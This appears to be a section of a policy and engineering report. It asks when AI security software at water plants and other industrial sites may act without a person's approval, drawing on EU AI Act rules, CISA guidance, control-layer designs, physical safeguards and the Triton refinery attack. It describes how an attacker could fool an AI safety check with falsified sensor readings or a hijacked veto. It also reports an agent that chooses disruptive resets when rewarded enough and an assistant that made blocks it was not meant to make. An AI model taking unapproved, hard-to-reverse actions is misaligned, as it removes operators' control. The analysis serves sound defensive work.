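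The agencies distinguish between passive systems, which make recommendations, and active systems, which directly influence control. Staff can put a passive system's recommendations through the plant's existing change procedure. The agencies warn that with active systems, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". This is a particular difficulty for supervision with override, because an operator who learns of a mistake only after it has spread may reverse the software's action too late.

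Where AI changes control logic while the plant is running, the agencies recommend building in points where a person must intervene. These can depend on a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the plant's state. At the water plant, the software might adjust the chlorine dose within a narrow range but need a person's approval to go outside it. It might also need approval if a separate float switch and the level sensor gave conflicting readings, or before it switched the pumps from automatic to manual operation.

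Under the guidance, operators should also define when a plant should stop using AI and return to conventional automation or manual operation. In the winter detector example, the utility could set the pump to return to the 60 and 90 per cent rule if the forecast misses actual demand by more than 20 per cent for two hours. The predicted 40 cubic metres an hour is 60 per cent above the actual 25, so the switch would occur well before the tank overflowed, without anyone having to approve it at the time. A fixed rule can therefore limit some of the damage from drift as well as a person can, if someone has chosen a sensible threshold.

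The agencies are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, partly because the models can produce plausible but false information. They hold people responsible for functional safety, meaning the physical safety of the plant and those around it. They also recommend logging AI decisions under an identity separate from any ordinary user's, so that investigators can tell whether a person or the AI issued a command.

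This advice is useful but voluntary, and it is based on expert judgement rather than trials comparing plants with and without prior approval. BP and several security companies, including Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to it. Its worked examples concern software that predicts when machinery will need maintenance, which gives an operator days or weeks to respond. A utility has to decide for itself how the same limits should apply to software that responds to an attack within seconds.

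### Oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires companies that develop AI systems classified as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits and guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system in a safe state.

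Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives, including measures against tampering with training data. A detector that worked only in summer would have trouble meeting that standard. Under Article 26, the organisations that use a system, called deployers, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system's performance, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

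None of these articles generally requires prior approval. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. For remote biometric identification, the Act does require that two people normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for water or power. A plant could therefore let software stop a pump while an operator watched and still comply with Article 14, as long as the operator had a workable way to intervene.

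These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to critical infrastructure and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts.

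The Act does not cover systems in use before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly. The law firm McCann FitzGerald adds in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) that systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility that installs an AI system in 2027 could therefore run it for many years without these oversight duties.

### Whether the Act covers an automated defender

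For critical infrastructure, the EU AI Act's high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component. Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory preamble, states that components intended solely for cybersecurity do not qualify. Software that defends a plant against attack might therefore be exempt from the human oversight requirement, even if it can stop a pump.

Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, an AI system in this field is high-risk only if it meets three conditions, according to McCann FitzGerald. Its provider must intend it as a safety component, its use must concern the operation of infrastructure such as water or electricity supply, and the organisation using it must have official status as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. A plant that supplies one small town might well lack that status, in which case the same software would not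 be high-risk under this test.

Under the draft, AI that monitors a power grid's networks for cyberattacks is not high-risk, but AI that looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data is high-risk if it monitors critical functions such as load distribution, stability or shutdown procedures. The two systems could use similar methods and raise an alarm about the same attack.

Le and Stadler's agent would probably fall outside the category because its purpose is to remove intruders, even though some of its resets can interrupt control of a tank. A detector that compares the tank level with the flow and stops the pump before an overflow would probably qualify at a designated utility, because it protects the plant from jammed sensors as well as attackers. On this reading, the duty depends more on the software's purpose than on how it can affect the process.

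The Digital Omnibus gives the provider's description even more weight. Under its recitals, an AI system has a safety function when its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A vendor could therefore have an incentive to market a defender as purely a cybersecurity product. The question does not arise for a hand-written rule that stops the pump at 90 per cent, because software that only follows rules written by people is not AI under the Act.

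SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reports, however, that the Commission also accepts that a system with no safety purpose can be a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health, safety or property. Software that could stop the dosing pump by mistake seems to fit that description. But Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity without mentioning what happens when they fail, so the two tests lead to different conclusions.

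According to the Open Legal Blog Archive (2026), the Commission's guidance on the rules for products lists AI used for cybersecurity as potentially within scope and considers a system's influence over hazardous processes. A defender built into a regulated machine might therefore be subject to an oversight duty that would not apply to the same defender at a waterworks. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of connected products but does not specify who should approve a response.

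The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so they will not settle the matter even when adopted. For now, a utility that wants a person to approve its defender's actions would be wise to write that requirement into the purchase contract.

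### Keeping responsibility by setting rules in advance

Critics of prior approval reply that a person can be responsible for an automatic action without agreeing to it at the time. Nobody approves each trip of a circuit breaker, but the engineer who chose its rating is responsible for that choice. Sharma and Pursiainen use the term "human-in-command" for a similar arrangement, in which people set the goals, safety limits and thresholds for calling in a human, and the AI operates only within them. A rule that engineers have tested, reviewed and signed may also be better evidence of a considered decision than a quick approval by phone in the middle of the night.

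Prior approval also depends on a rule set in advance for what happens if the operator does not answer. If the inlet pump keeps running under that rule and the tank overflows, the utility's decision months earlier is partly the cause.

Supporters of approval can answer that people take meaningful responsibility only for situations they have considered. An engineer who allowed the software to stop the inlet pump may have had an ordinary night in mind, with no fire or unusual demand. Responsibility is even harder to assign when software has learned its behaviour. Le and Stadler chose the penalty for each reset, but nobody wrote a rule for when the agent should reset a tank process. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that delegating decisions to such systems blurs responsibility among designers, operators and owners. Even with limits set in advance, they would have a person agree before the system restores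 or reconfigures a service, because an error there could cause major harm.

That answer holds only if the person can judge the request. If an attacker controls an operator's screen and she approves a shutdown because it is recommended there, the log records her name but her approval adds no check. Blaming her afterwards would be unfair and would do little to prevent the next mistake. Article 26 addresses part of this problem by requiring the named person to have competence and authority.

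Responsibility also doesn't always require prior approval. The operator can reasonably be held responsible for an automatic stop of the inlet pump if she learns of it promptly and can restart the pump in time. But a mistaken stop of the dosing pump cannot be undone, so she can prevent harm only before the software acts.

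## The case for automatic action within limits people set

Some researchers think a utility should choose between software and people separately for each action, because operators can undo only some mistaken actions. Software would act immediately where a mistake is easy to undo, and a person would have to approve any other action. People would still set the software's limits, and could do so during working hours with colleagues to consult.

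This arrangement requires more work from a utility than the others do. Someone has to list the automatic actions, work out what each could damage, and keep the list up to date.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have long treated automation as a matter of degree. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised an early scale that rates each system as a whole from one to ten. At one of the middle levels, the computer gives a person a limited time to veto an action before carrying it out.

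*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can set each function anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic.

Under their scheme, the disagreement about the water plant is only over who selects the action. Even when a person must approve the action first, sensors collect the readings, software compares the level with the flow, and a controller stops the pump. Supporters of action within limits go further than the scheme by letting the selection be automatic for some actions and manual for others, so that software selects a pump stop but a person selects a controller restart.

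Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work and can create new demands for coordination. If software stops the inlet pump at 2 a.m., the operator no longer has to decide whether to stop it, but she has to find out that it has stopped, work out why, and judge when to restart it.

### Catalogue, check, veto and log

*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) describes such a design for industrial plants in detail. Like Le and Stadler's agent, it uses software to estimate from incomplete evidence how far an intruder has got, and a strategy learned in simulation to propose a response. It adds a separate layer that decides whether the response may go ahead.

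That layer starts with a catalogue of permitted actions. For each action, the plant's staff record in advance the equipment it affects, its security benefit, its side effects, the approval it needs, its maximum duration, how to reverse it and what to log. The catalogue could include logging more traffic at one named gateway for 30 minutes. "Block suspicious traffic" would be too vague to include until somebody specified the protocol, the devices at each end, the duration and the approval needed.

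At the example plant, the entry for stopping the inlet pump might allow the pump to stay off for two hours without approval. If the tank starts 90 per cent full, normal demand lowers it to 74 per cent in that time. Even if firefighters raise total demand to 150 cubic metres an hour, the tank is still 30 per cent full after two hours.

The time limit needs as much thought as the action. If the level reading is still stuck when the two hours run out, the pump restarts and keeps running, and the tank overflows at ten past six instead of ten to three. The delay gives the operator more than three extra hours to wake up and drive to the plant, but it does not solve the problem.

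The second part is an independent check, which Ghanem calls a safety shield. It can be written as a simple rule:

executed action = π(b) if Σ(π(b), b) = 1, and a_safe otherwise

Here b is the software's current estimate of the plant's condition, π(b) is the action the learned strategy proposes, and Σ is the check, which returns 1 if the action is allowed. If the action is not allowed, the system takes a_safe instead, a harmless default such as changing nothing or only increasing monitoring. For instance, the check forbids unauthorised changes to safety instrumented systems and any action that would delay control traffic beyond a set threshold.

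Le and Stadler's agent has no such barrier. It avoids disruptive resets only because they reduce its score, and it will still choose one if the expected gain is large enough. Ghanem also uses penalties in training but does not rely on them, because "a reward shaped to discourage unsafe actions is not a circuit that prevents them". He wants the check to be simpler and more cautious than the software it restrains, so that engineers can verify it separately.

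A check can sometimes work without the local knowledge that supporters of prior approval emphasise. Software can't determine from the outlet meter whether a fire or a burst main caused a sudden rise in demand. But if the tank is losing 150 cubic metres an hour and gaining 100, it can't overflow, so the check can keep the inlet pump running whatever the cause. This assumes the meter is accurate.

Ghanem's design has rules for approval but no veto period. A utility could add one for actions that can wait a little but shouldn't wait all night. The period has to be short enough that the action still works when it ends. Because the action goes ahead if nobody objects, a veto period suits only actions the utility would accept with nobody watching.

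The last part is the log, where Ghanem's system records the time of every action, the estimate behind the decision, the checks and approvals, the result, what happened afterwards and whether anyone reversed it. The morning shift could then see that software stopped the pump and why.

### Who should decide six responses at the water plant

A workable rule is that software may act at once if the operator could undo a mistake before it did harm. If the action would be hard to undo, the software should first give her a chance to object. If she could not undo it, she should approve it beforehand. The table applies this rule to six responses.

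| Response | Physical effect | Undoing a mistake | Time to harm from the attack | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record more network traffic | None | Stop recording | No physical effect yet | Software |
| Refuse a tenfold chlorine dose | The dose stays as it was | Operator releases the order | Minutes | Software, with override |
| Stop the inlet pump at 90 per cent | The tank stops filling | Restart the pump remotely | 50 minutes | Software, with override |
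| Cut the controller off from the network | None at first; the pumps run on the local rule | Drive to the plant and reconnect it | Depends on the intruder's next step | Software, after a ten-minute veto period |
| Restart the controller | Nothing controls the pumps during the restart | Impossible once it has begun | Depends on what the intruder has altered | Operator |
| Stop only the dosing pump | Undisinfected water enters the tank | Impossible | Minutes, if the pump is overdosing | Operator |

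The chlorine order shows why some responses can't be delayed even to give a person time to veto them. If the plant accepted a tenfold dose for ten minutes while the operator considered it, the chlorine in a well-mixed tank that was 60 per cent full would rise by nearly half. Refusing the order does little harm by comparison, since the old dose continues and the operator can release the order if it proves genuine.

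Isolation is harder to classify. Its lack of immediate physical effect is a reason to let software do it freely, but it also cuts the link the operator would use to reverse it, so she would have to drive for half an hour to do so. The veto period lets her object if she is in the middle of a remote repair. If she is asleep and doesn't object, the isolation goes ahead and the pumps follow the same local rule they follow every night.

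Stopping only the dosing pump could let untreated water into the tank, but waiting for approval is also dangerous if the pump is overdosing. A better catalogue would let software stop both the dosing pump and the pump that fills the tank. No water would then enter the tank, and the stored water would give the operator hours to respond. If the shutdown was a mistake, the operator could correct it by restarting the pumps, whereas nobody could undo the release of untreated water into the tank.

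This kind of redesign may be the strongest argument for the approach. Writing the catalogue prompts engineers to look for a safer action, instead of taking the given one for granted and asking only who should approve it.

### How Ghanem tested the proposal

Ghanem tested the system on a simulated factory with 120 employees, three production cells and 74 networked devices, including 12 controllers.

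In the simulated attack, AI tools help an intruder write a convincing message about a firmware update, and an engineer enters a password on a fake page. Someone then logs in from an unusual place outside normal hours. In response, the system asks vendors for stronger authentication and records their sessions. When engineering software starts up on a workstation with no maintenance planned, the system proposes planting decoy project files and checking commands to the controllers more closely. If the evidence became stronger, it could propose temporarily restricting those commands, but an operator would have to agree.

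Ghanem compared this system with three others across 1,000 simulated attacks. The first kept the factory's existing controls, the second added monitoring at the most exposed points, and the third tightened security whenever a measurement passed a fixed threshold.

| Defence | Attacks that reached the physical process | Mean time to detection | Mean time to containment | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
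| Existing controls | 24.7% | 196 min | 310 min | 9 |
| Extra monitoring | 13.1% | 134 min | 220 min | 13 |
| Fixed thresholds | 7.1% | 86 min | 145 min | 22 |
| Ghanem's system | 3.3% | 51 min | 90 min | 11 |

The most informative comparison is between Ghanem's system and fixed thresholds. The system let through fewer than half as many attacks and raised half as many false alarms, because it combined several weak signals before reacting instead of reacting to each one. It also scored 36 out of 100 on an index of analysts' workload, storage, computing and delay, where lower is better, compared with 44 for fixed thresholds. The existing controls scored 22, so the extra protection added to the overall burden.

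All four defences followed the same hard safety rules, such as never blocking critical traffic without approval, so the differences in these figures come from how each one chose among permitted actions and do not measure the value of the rules. A test of that would run the same software with and without the rules and count the harmful actions. Ghanem recommends that practitioners count safety violations and successful reversals, but his comparison of the four defences includes neither.

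The simulation also provides little evidence about stopping pumps. The system adjusted monitoring, authentication, decoys, command checks and response preparations, but it couldn't change the factory's hardwired safety functions. The simulation's times start at the attacker's first action, which may come long before any physical effect, so the 90 minutes can't be compared with the 50 minutes the water tank takes to overflow. Ghanem assumes reliable data and training scenarios that resemble real attacks, and says the next step is trials in more realistic test environments.

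His plan for introducing the system is cautious. A plant would first inventory its equipment, pick out measures that are easy to reverse, and train the software in simulation. The software would then only give advice, and the system would record whether staff accepted or rejected each suggestion. After that, the plant would begin to automate actions, starting with temporary increases in logging. Actions with large effects would still need approval unless the plant had authorised them in advance for a specific emergency. The water utility could therefore let software stop the inlet pump without approval only if it had already named an imminent overflow as such an emergency.

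### A formula for autonomy

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for software used by security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. At level 0 analysts do everything, and at level 1 the software makes recommendations. At level 2 it prepares a response and waits for approval of critical steps. At level 3 it acts while people supervise, and at level 4 people mostly audit its actions afterwards.

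The level depends on the task. They calculate autonomy, A, on a scale from 0 to 1:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk, and T is the analysts' trust in the software, all between 0 and 1. The two λs are weights. Trust is a weighted average of how explainable the software is, how it has performed and how certain its outputs are. A result of about 0.4–0.6 means level 2, 0.7–0.8 means level 3, and 0.9 or more means level 4.

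The formula reflects the sensible idea that software should get more autonomy as it proves trustworthy, but it would give a poor answer for the dosing pump. Stopping the pump is simple but risky, so suppose C is 0.2, R is 0.9, both weights are 0.5 and trust is 0.5. Autonomy comes to about 0.73, which is level 3, and the software stops the pump without asking for approval. If trust rises to 0.9, autonomy rises to about 0.95, or level 4. With full trust, risk no longer affects the result.

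The underlying problem is that the formula has no term for whether a mistake can be undone. Software with a good record is less likely to make a mistake, but untreated water can't be recalled once it has been released. A utility that used the formula would need a separate rule that caps autonomy for irreversible actions, however much the staff trust the software.

Mohsin and colleagues were more careful in practice than the formula requires. They tested an AI assistant built on an OpenAI GPT model in war games on a simulated port with 55 virtual machines. Attackers falsified the depth readings for a shipping channel, tampered with a conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and interfered with a driverless train. The assistant mostly worked at level 2 and needed approval for major actions, although the analysts gave it more freedom as they came to trust it.

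The mean time to respond fell from eight hours to 90 minutes, and the share of false alarms fell from 70 to 35 per cent. The software may not account for all of this improvement, because the analysts were also learning to work with the assistant during the exercises. They sometimes had to reverse blocks that the assistant was not meant to make, which suggests that human override can work for network blocks, since people can lift them quickly. In the train exercise, however, the assistant also isolated controllers, and doing that on a moving train could have physical consequences that nobody can undo with a software command.

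### Sorting by the severity of the alert

*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for university and school networks that classifies alerts as low, medium or high risk. It puts low-risk alerts on a watch list and moves them to a higher class if they recur. It sends medium-risk alerts to an administrator, who approves or rejects the proposed response. For high-risk alerts, it can block the source immediately if the institution's policy and the safety checks allow it.

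Huynh and colleagues take almost the reverse of Ghanem's approach. They sort alerts by how dangerous the attack looks and give the most dangerous ones the fastest automatic response, whereas Ghanem sorts responses by how much they could disrupt and requires a person for the most disruptive. Each approach makes sense in its own setting. On a school network, the usual response is to block an address for a limited time, so an error is tolerable and a serious attack justifies the risk. At a water plant, the most alarming evidence may lead to the most drastic response, and automating that response would let software take the actions that are hardest to undo.

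Some of the engineering would transfer well. Fixed rules classify each alert and choose the response, and a language model only adds advice. The system checks a list of protected addresses when the alert arrives and again just before it acts. It records the administrator's approval separately from the result, since a firewall can fail to carry out an approved block. If the system crashes halfway through an action, it checks whether the block is in place on the firewall instead of simply repeating the action. If it can't tell, it waits for a person. At the water plant, the same precaution could prevent a second controller restart when nobody knows whether the first one finished.

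The system passed all 30 tests of its classification rules and all 10 tests of its approval process. But Huynh and colleagues used simulated alerts on a single computer and have not tried the system with working administrators. The tests show that the software follows its rules, but they don't establish whether those rules are right.

Their results support keeping language models out of the decision. Output from the rules and a fixed set of reference notes met every automatic quality criterion in all 30 trials. When the team added a small language model, the output met them all in only 18 trials, needed correction every time, and took an average of 38 seconds longer to produce.

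### What US guidance says about enforcement

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US government departments and agencies, might seem to favour automatic enforcement. Zero trust is an approach to security in which the system checks every request for access, even from users and devices already inside the network. Software normally makes these checks, and in an office it can refuse a doubtful request with little harm.

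The guidance sets no general rule on automatic responses in industrial plants, but its advice is much closer to automatic action within set limits than to full automation. Plants should define the scope of any automatic blocking carefully, because it may interfere with operators' work or compromise safety. They should also decide in advance when and where to disconnect systems and who has authority to do it. Security teams should work out with operators which functions can continue in isolation and for how long. CISA also considers emergency access essential, so that a security control can't lock out an operator who needs to act.

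The agencies would also have plants make the hardest choices case by case. If an intruder has reached the network that carries the safety systems, shutting down may be wise because it limits the damage to lost money. If the intruder has reached only an engineering workstation disconnected from everything else, the plant may reasonably keep running.

CISA's guidance, unlike the table above, does not give software the authority to isolate equipment after a veto period. A utility that followed the guidance closely would leave that decision to named staff. That is safer if someone is always on duty, but a plant with one person on call would have to accept a delay or pay for a second person.

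### Where the limits can fail

A catalogue covers only what people foresaw when they wrote it, and sorting actions one at a time can miss how they combine. Suppose the catalogue lets software cut the controller off from the network and stop the pump, because each action is acceptable by itself. If the software isolates the controller first and then finds that the tank is about to overflow, it can no longer send the command to stop the pump. If it stops the pump first and then isolates the controller, the operator can't restart the pump from home. The catalogue therefore needs rules about sequences, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly as a plant adds actions.

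The default response to a blocked action can also be wrong. In Ghanem's design, the system may leave everything as it is when the check blocks an action. That is usually sensible for a change to network security, but if the check wrongly blocks a command to stop the inlet pump, doing nothing floods the street. A plant needs a default for each process, and for some processes no default is safe for long.

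Limits go out of date, as backups do. A limit on the stroke rate that predates the stronger dosing pump would permit twice the intended dose. CISA recommends reviewing response plans at least every quarter, testing them at least once a year, and doing both after any event that raises the risk. A small utility may not manage that, but it could give each catalogue entry an expiry date, after which the action needs approval again. If nobody renewed the approval, the plant would respond more slowly, but its software would not keep using outdated limits.

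The power to veto an automatic action is no protection if the operator sleeps through the warning. A manager who later sees in the log that she had ten minutes to object might treat her silence as a decision. An attacker can also make silence more likely by flooding her phone with alerts or cutting its connection. Worse, an intruder with access to her account could veto the defence. The veto should therefore use a separate channel, and the software should call a second person if the operator does not confirm that she has seen the warning.

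The most serious weakness is that the check and the learned strategy use the same estimate of the plant's condition, b, as the formula shows. Ghanem makes the check independent of the strategy itself, so an error in the strategy need not affect it. But if an attacker falsifies the outlet meter to show heavy demand, the check will wrongly rule out an overflow and block the only action that would prevent it. An intruder who could rewrite the check's program could defeat it without falsifying a reading.

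CISA advises plants to consider monitoring over a network that shares no traffic with the one under attack, which would be part of a remedy. The check could run there and take its readings from a second set of sensors. For a small utility, this setup might cost more than the software it limits, and a float switch wired directly to the pump's power supply would stop an overflow without any network.

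## The case for physical safeguards and manual operation

Many engineers would install a float switch before deciding who must approve which actions. They think neither software nor a person should be the last defence against physical harm, because one false reading can cause both to err. A float switch responds directly to the water level, so a false reading on the screen doesn't affect it.

In *Securing water systems against cyber-threats*, Menser (2025) describes the premise adopted at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government research centre, that determined attackers will find a way in however many safeguards a system has. Engineers should therefore design equipment that suffers little damage, or fails safely, when an intruder controls its software.

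### Relief valves, limits, trips and safety controllers

In a relief valve, a spring holds a plug shut against the pressure in a vessel. When the pressure overcomes the spring, the plug lifts and lets gas or liquid out. In the simulated reactor that Cárdenas and colleagues attacked, a large enough relief valve set to open at 2,950 kPa would have kept the pressure below the 3,000 kPa limit even with the vent closed. The attack would still have wasted raw material, and the plant would have needed somewhere safe to send the gas.

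A mechanical limit restricts what a machine can physically do. For example, a metal stop can prevent a valve from closing completely, and a small pump can't deliver a large dose.

A hard-wired trip, such as a float switch, cuts a machine's power directly when a measurement passes a limit. Slides from the American Public Works Association (APWA) recommend a similar safeguard against excess pressure in water mains, with a pressure switch downstream of each pump wired to the pump controller. An intruder on the network can't overrule the switch if the controller is a simple motor starter, but could reprogram a programmable controller to ignore it.

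A safety instrumented system can handle more complicated dangers, such as a temperature that is safe at one pressure and unsafe at another. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, explains that these systems stop the machinery or the heating when they detect a dangerous condition, and prevent the ordinary controls from continuing. Their outputs can also go to a safe state if the processors fail or, in some designs, lose power.

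But a safety controller is generally still a type of PLC and, unlike a relief valve, has a program that somebody can change. It is built to stricter standards than an ordinary controller, but those standards mainly protect against faults.

### Cyber-informed engineering

INL's method for choosing such safeguards is called cyber-informed engineering. Engineers assume that an attacker has defeated the security, work out the worst physical result, and change the design so that this result is impossible or much less damaging. Lampe and Gold (2025) stress in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* that engineers don't have to become security experts to do this. They already know the physical limits of their equipment, such as the pressure at which a pipe bursts.

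Lampe and Gold call the resulting safeguards engineered controls and describe three types:

- *Direct replacement* swaps digital logic for a physical mechanism. At the water plant, float switches could turn the inlet pump on and off in place of the controller.
- *Redundancy* combines a physical mechanism with the digital one. The pump might run only if the controller orders it and a float switch also allows it.
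- *A boundary* adds a physical threshold behind the digital one, such as a relief valve that opens above the controller's own pressure limit.

Lampe and Wright (2024), in *Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides*, apply the method to a station about to get cloud-based remote control. Although the software vendor and the cloud provider both have good security, the engineers ask what an intruder could do, and find that switching the pumps on and off quickly could damage them and cause an 18-month outage.

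They think the ideal control would be governed by physics, off the network, visible to staff and compatible with the existing protections. They suggest a timer relay, an inexpensive device that can enforce a minimum wait between starts. With a five-minute wait, an intruder could start a pump no more than 12 times an hour, however many commands he sent.

The engineers also simplify the pump's controls. They had considered a variable frequency drive, which adjusts a motor's speed and communicates over the network. The pump only needs to turn on and off, so they use a relay and a plain electrical signal instead. This leaves an intruder one fewer device to reprogram, although the station would lose any energy savings from varying the pump's speed.

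This approach ranks engineered controls above written procedures. Idaho National Laboratory describes policies and procedures as usually cheap but less effective than removing a hazard, substituting something safer or building in a control. For example, a rule that forbids staff to restart a pump within five minutes of stopping it won't prevent an intruder from doing so.

Lampe and Gold acknowledge that physical controls are hard to scale because engineers often design them for one situation. A software update can reach a thousand sites overnight, but timer relays require a visit to each site. The fictional small utility in Wright and Lampe's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook* (2024) has this concern, since it would have to buy and maintain the same control at every pumping station.

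Cyber-informed engineering also allows software. Lampe and Gold count a controller program that can resist false inputs as an engineered control, which would include replacing suspect readings with predictions, as in the simulated reactor. They warn that such a program remains vulnerable to an attack on its own logic, so it can't replace a float switch as the last defence.

According to Menser, Idaho's environmental department now favours grant applications from water utilities that include the method, and 45 per cent of those who responded to its letters in autumn 2024 planned to include it. A consultant whose firm works with INL told Menser that 80 per cent of the necessary changes are relatively straightforward. These are signs of interest, but nobody has yet compared attacks on plants that use the method with attacks on plants that don't. The case for the method rests mainly on physics,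 which gives good reason to believe a float switch will work but weaker reason to believe engineers will think of every dangerous outcome.

### Which attacks become harmless at the water plant

Suppose the water plant installs a float switch that cuts power to the inlet pump when the tank is 95 per cent full and restores it at 85 per cent. It also replaces the chlorine pump with one that can deliver at most twice the normal dose, after checking that water with a double dose is safe to drink. Finally, it adds a timer relay to the inlet pump.

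| Attack | Result without safeguards | Result with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Level reading stuck at 70 per cent | Tank overflows | Float switch stops the pump at 95 per cent |
| False order to keep the inlet pump running | Tank overflows | Float switch stops the pump at 95 per cent |
| Order for ten times the chlorine | Dangerous dose within minutes | Dose doubles and goes no higher |
| Chlorine target raised slightly each day | Dose eventually becomes dangerous | Dose creeps up to double and stops there |
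| Inlet pump switched on and off rapidly | Damaged pump | Timer relay spaces out the starts |
| Order to stop only the dosing pump | Undisinfected water enters the tank | No change |
| Order to stop the inlet pump | Tank slowly empties | No change |

With the stuck reading, the float switch acts 25 minutes after the real level passes 90 per cent, which is halfway through the time to harm. The tank then drains to 85 per cent in an hour and a quarter, refills in 50 minutes, and repeats the cycle. The town has water all night and there is no flood, even if the operator sleeps through the attack and the software detects nothing.

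With the small dosing pump, the staff also don't have to settle whether a late-evening order to raise the chlorine by half is genuine. The pump can deliver that dose, and the water is still safe if the order is false. But the utility would need to bring in a second pump to give the tank a very strong dose after contamination.

Neither device helps if an attacker stops the disinfection. To guard against that, engineers could wire a flow switch on the chlorine line to the inlet pump, so that the pump stops whenever chlorine stops flowing. This is the paired shutdown from the catalogue of automatic actions, but it doesn't use software.

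The opposite fault also needs a switch. If the dosing pump keeps running while no water is coming in, chlorine collects in the pipe. Guidance from the State of Connecticut recommends wiring a flow switch in series with the dosing pump, so the pump gets power only when water is moving. The state doesn't accept a connection to the well pump's motor starter as the only protection. That makes sense, since a motor can have power while its pump moves no water.

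Physical safeguards also fail. A float that jams in the raised position stops the supply, causing a false alarm without any software involved. One that jams in the lowered position causes no trouble until it is needed, so somebody has to lift it regularly and check that the pump stops. A simple switch that turns equipment off may be the wrong safeguard where stopping is dangerous, as it can be on a power grid.

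### Security measures that lock out the operator

Security measures can also interfere with safety. The IEC 62443 standards, an international series on the security of industrial control systems, require that security measures not block essential functions, including those that keep a process safe and under control.

Account lockout shows why the rule is needed. An office system commonly disables an account after several wrong passwords, and the employee waits for the help desk. If the water plant's operator screen did the same, an intruder could enter wrong passwords on purpose and lock the operator out just as the tank passed 90 per cent. The lockout would be a provoked response, and the intruder could trigger it without knowing the correct password.

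Without lockout, an intruder can keep guessing passwords. Strong passwords reduce that risk, and they kept attackers out of the operator screens at some of the Polish wind and solar farms. The utility could also keep lockout for remote logins and put a panel of ordinary switches in the pump room, behind a locked door. An operator at the plant could then run the pumps without logging in.

The rule matters for automated defenders too. Koelemij warns against isolating a network path that carries information operators still need, silencing alarms that still matter in order to reduce noise, and blocking communications that safety monitoring depends on. People can make these mistakes as easily as software can, so the rule excludes some responses by either but doesn't settle who should approve a response.

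### The attack on a refinery's safety controllers

In 2017, attackers using malware known as Triton or Trisis reached the safety instrumented system at the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia. Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reconstructs the attack from public reports.

The attackers had entered the refinery's office network by May 2017 through a poorly configured firewall. Around 29 May, they used stolen administrator credentials to reach an engineering workstation in the plant's control system, and from there they worked towards the safety controllers.

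On 2 June, the attackers accidentally shut down one safety controller, which stopped the refinery. Engineers from Schneider Electric, which made the controller, attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure. The refinery restarted after seven days. The attackers were still inside its network and spent two more months testing their tools there.

At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six safety controllers began a shutdown and the whole refinery stopped again. It stayed closed for 10 days and lost about $938,000 in revenue. This time the owners started an investigation, which uncovered the attack. Responders found that the controllers had shut the plant down because the program code in their redundant processors failed a validation check. Researchers did not fully understand the malware until November.

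Each controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on every output, according to Dragos. If one processor's output differs from that of the other two, the controller takes it out of service. This design handles a random fault in one processor well, but an identical change to all three would pass the vote. In August the processors' code did not match, and the plant went to a safe state without requiring human approval.

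The controllers also had a simple physical defence, a key on the front that selects the operating mode. In run mode, nobody can freely change the program over the network. At the refinery, somebody had left the key in program mode. Dragos concludes that run mode would have made manipulation substantially less likely.

The case therefore gives physical safeguards only qualified support. The key was a sound idea, but it depended on a person turning it back after each job. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that Schneider Electric told customers to leave the key in program mode only when configuring the controller, and always to remove it and lock it away. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommended an alarm on operators' screens whenever the key is in program mode. Both measures are worthwhile, but the first relies on a procedure and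 the second on software. Technicians would be less likely to forget to turn the key back if the switch released it only in run mode, because they could not take the key with them while the controller was open to changes.

The refinery's safety controllers were also connected to its operations network, against recommended practice. Dragos explains that owners do this because sharing a network saves on wiring and support and lets operators see the safety system's readings on their ordinary screens. A firewall that lets data out but blocks programming would preserve most of that benefit. Engineers would then have to walk to a particular workstation to change the safety program, but they rarely need to change it.

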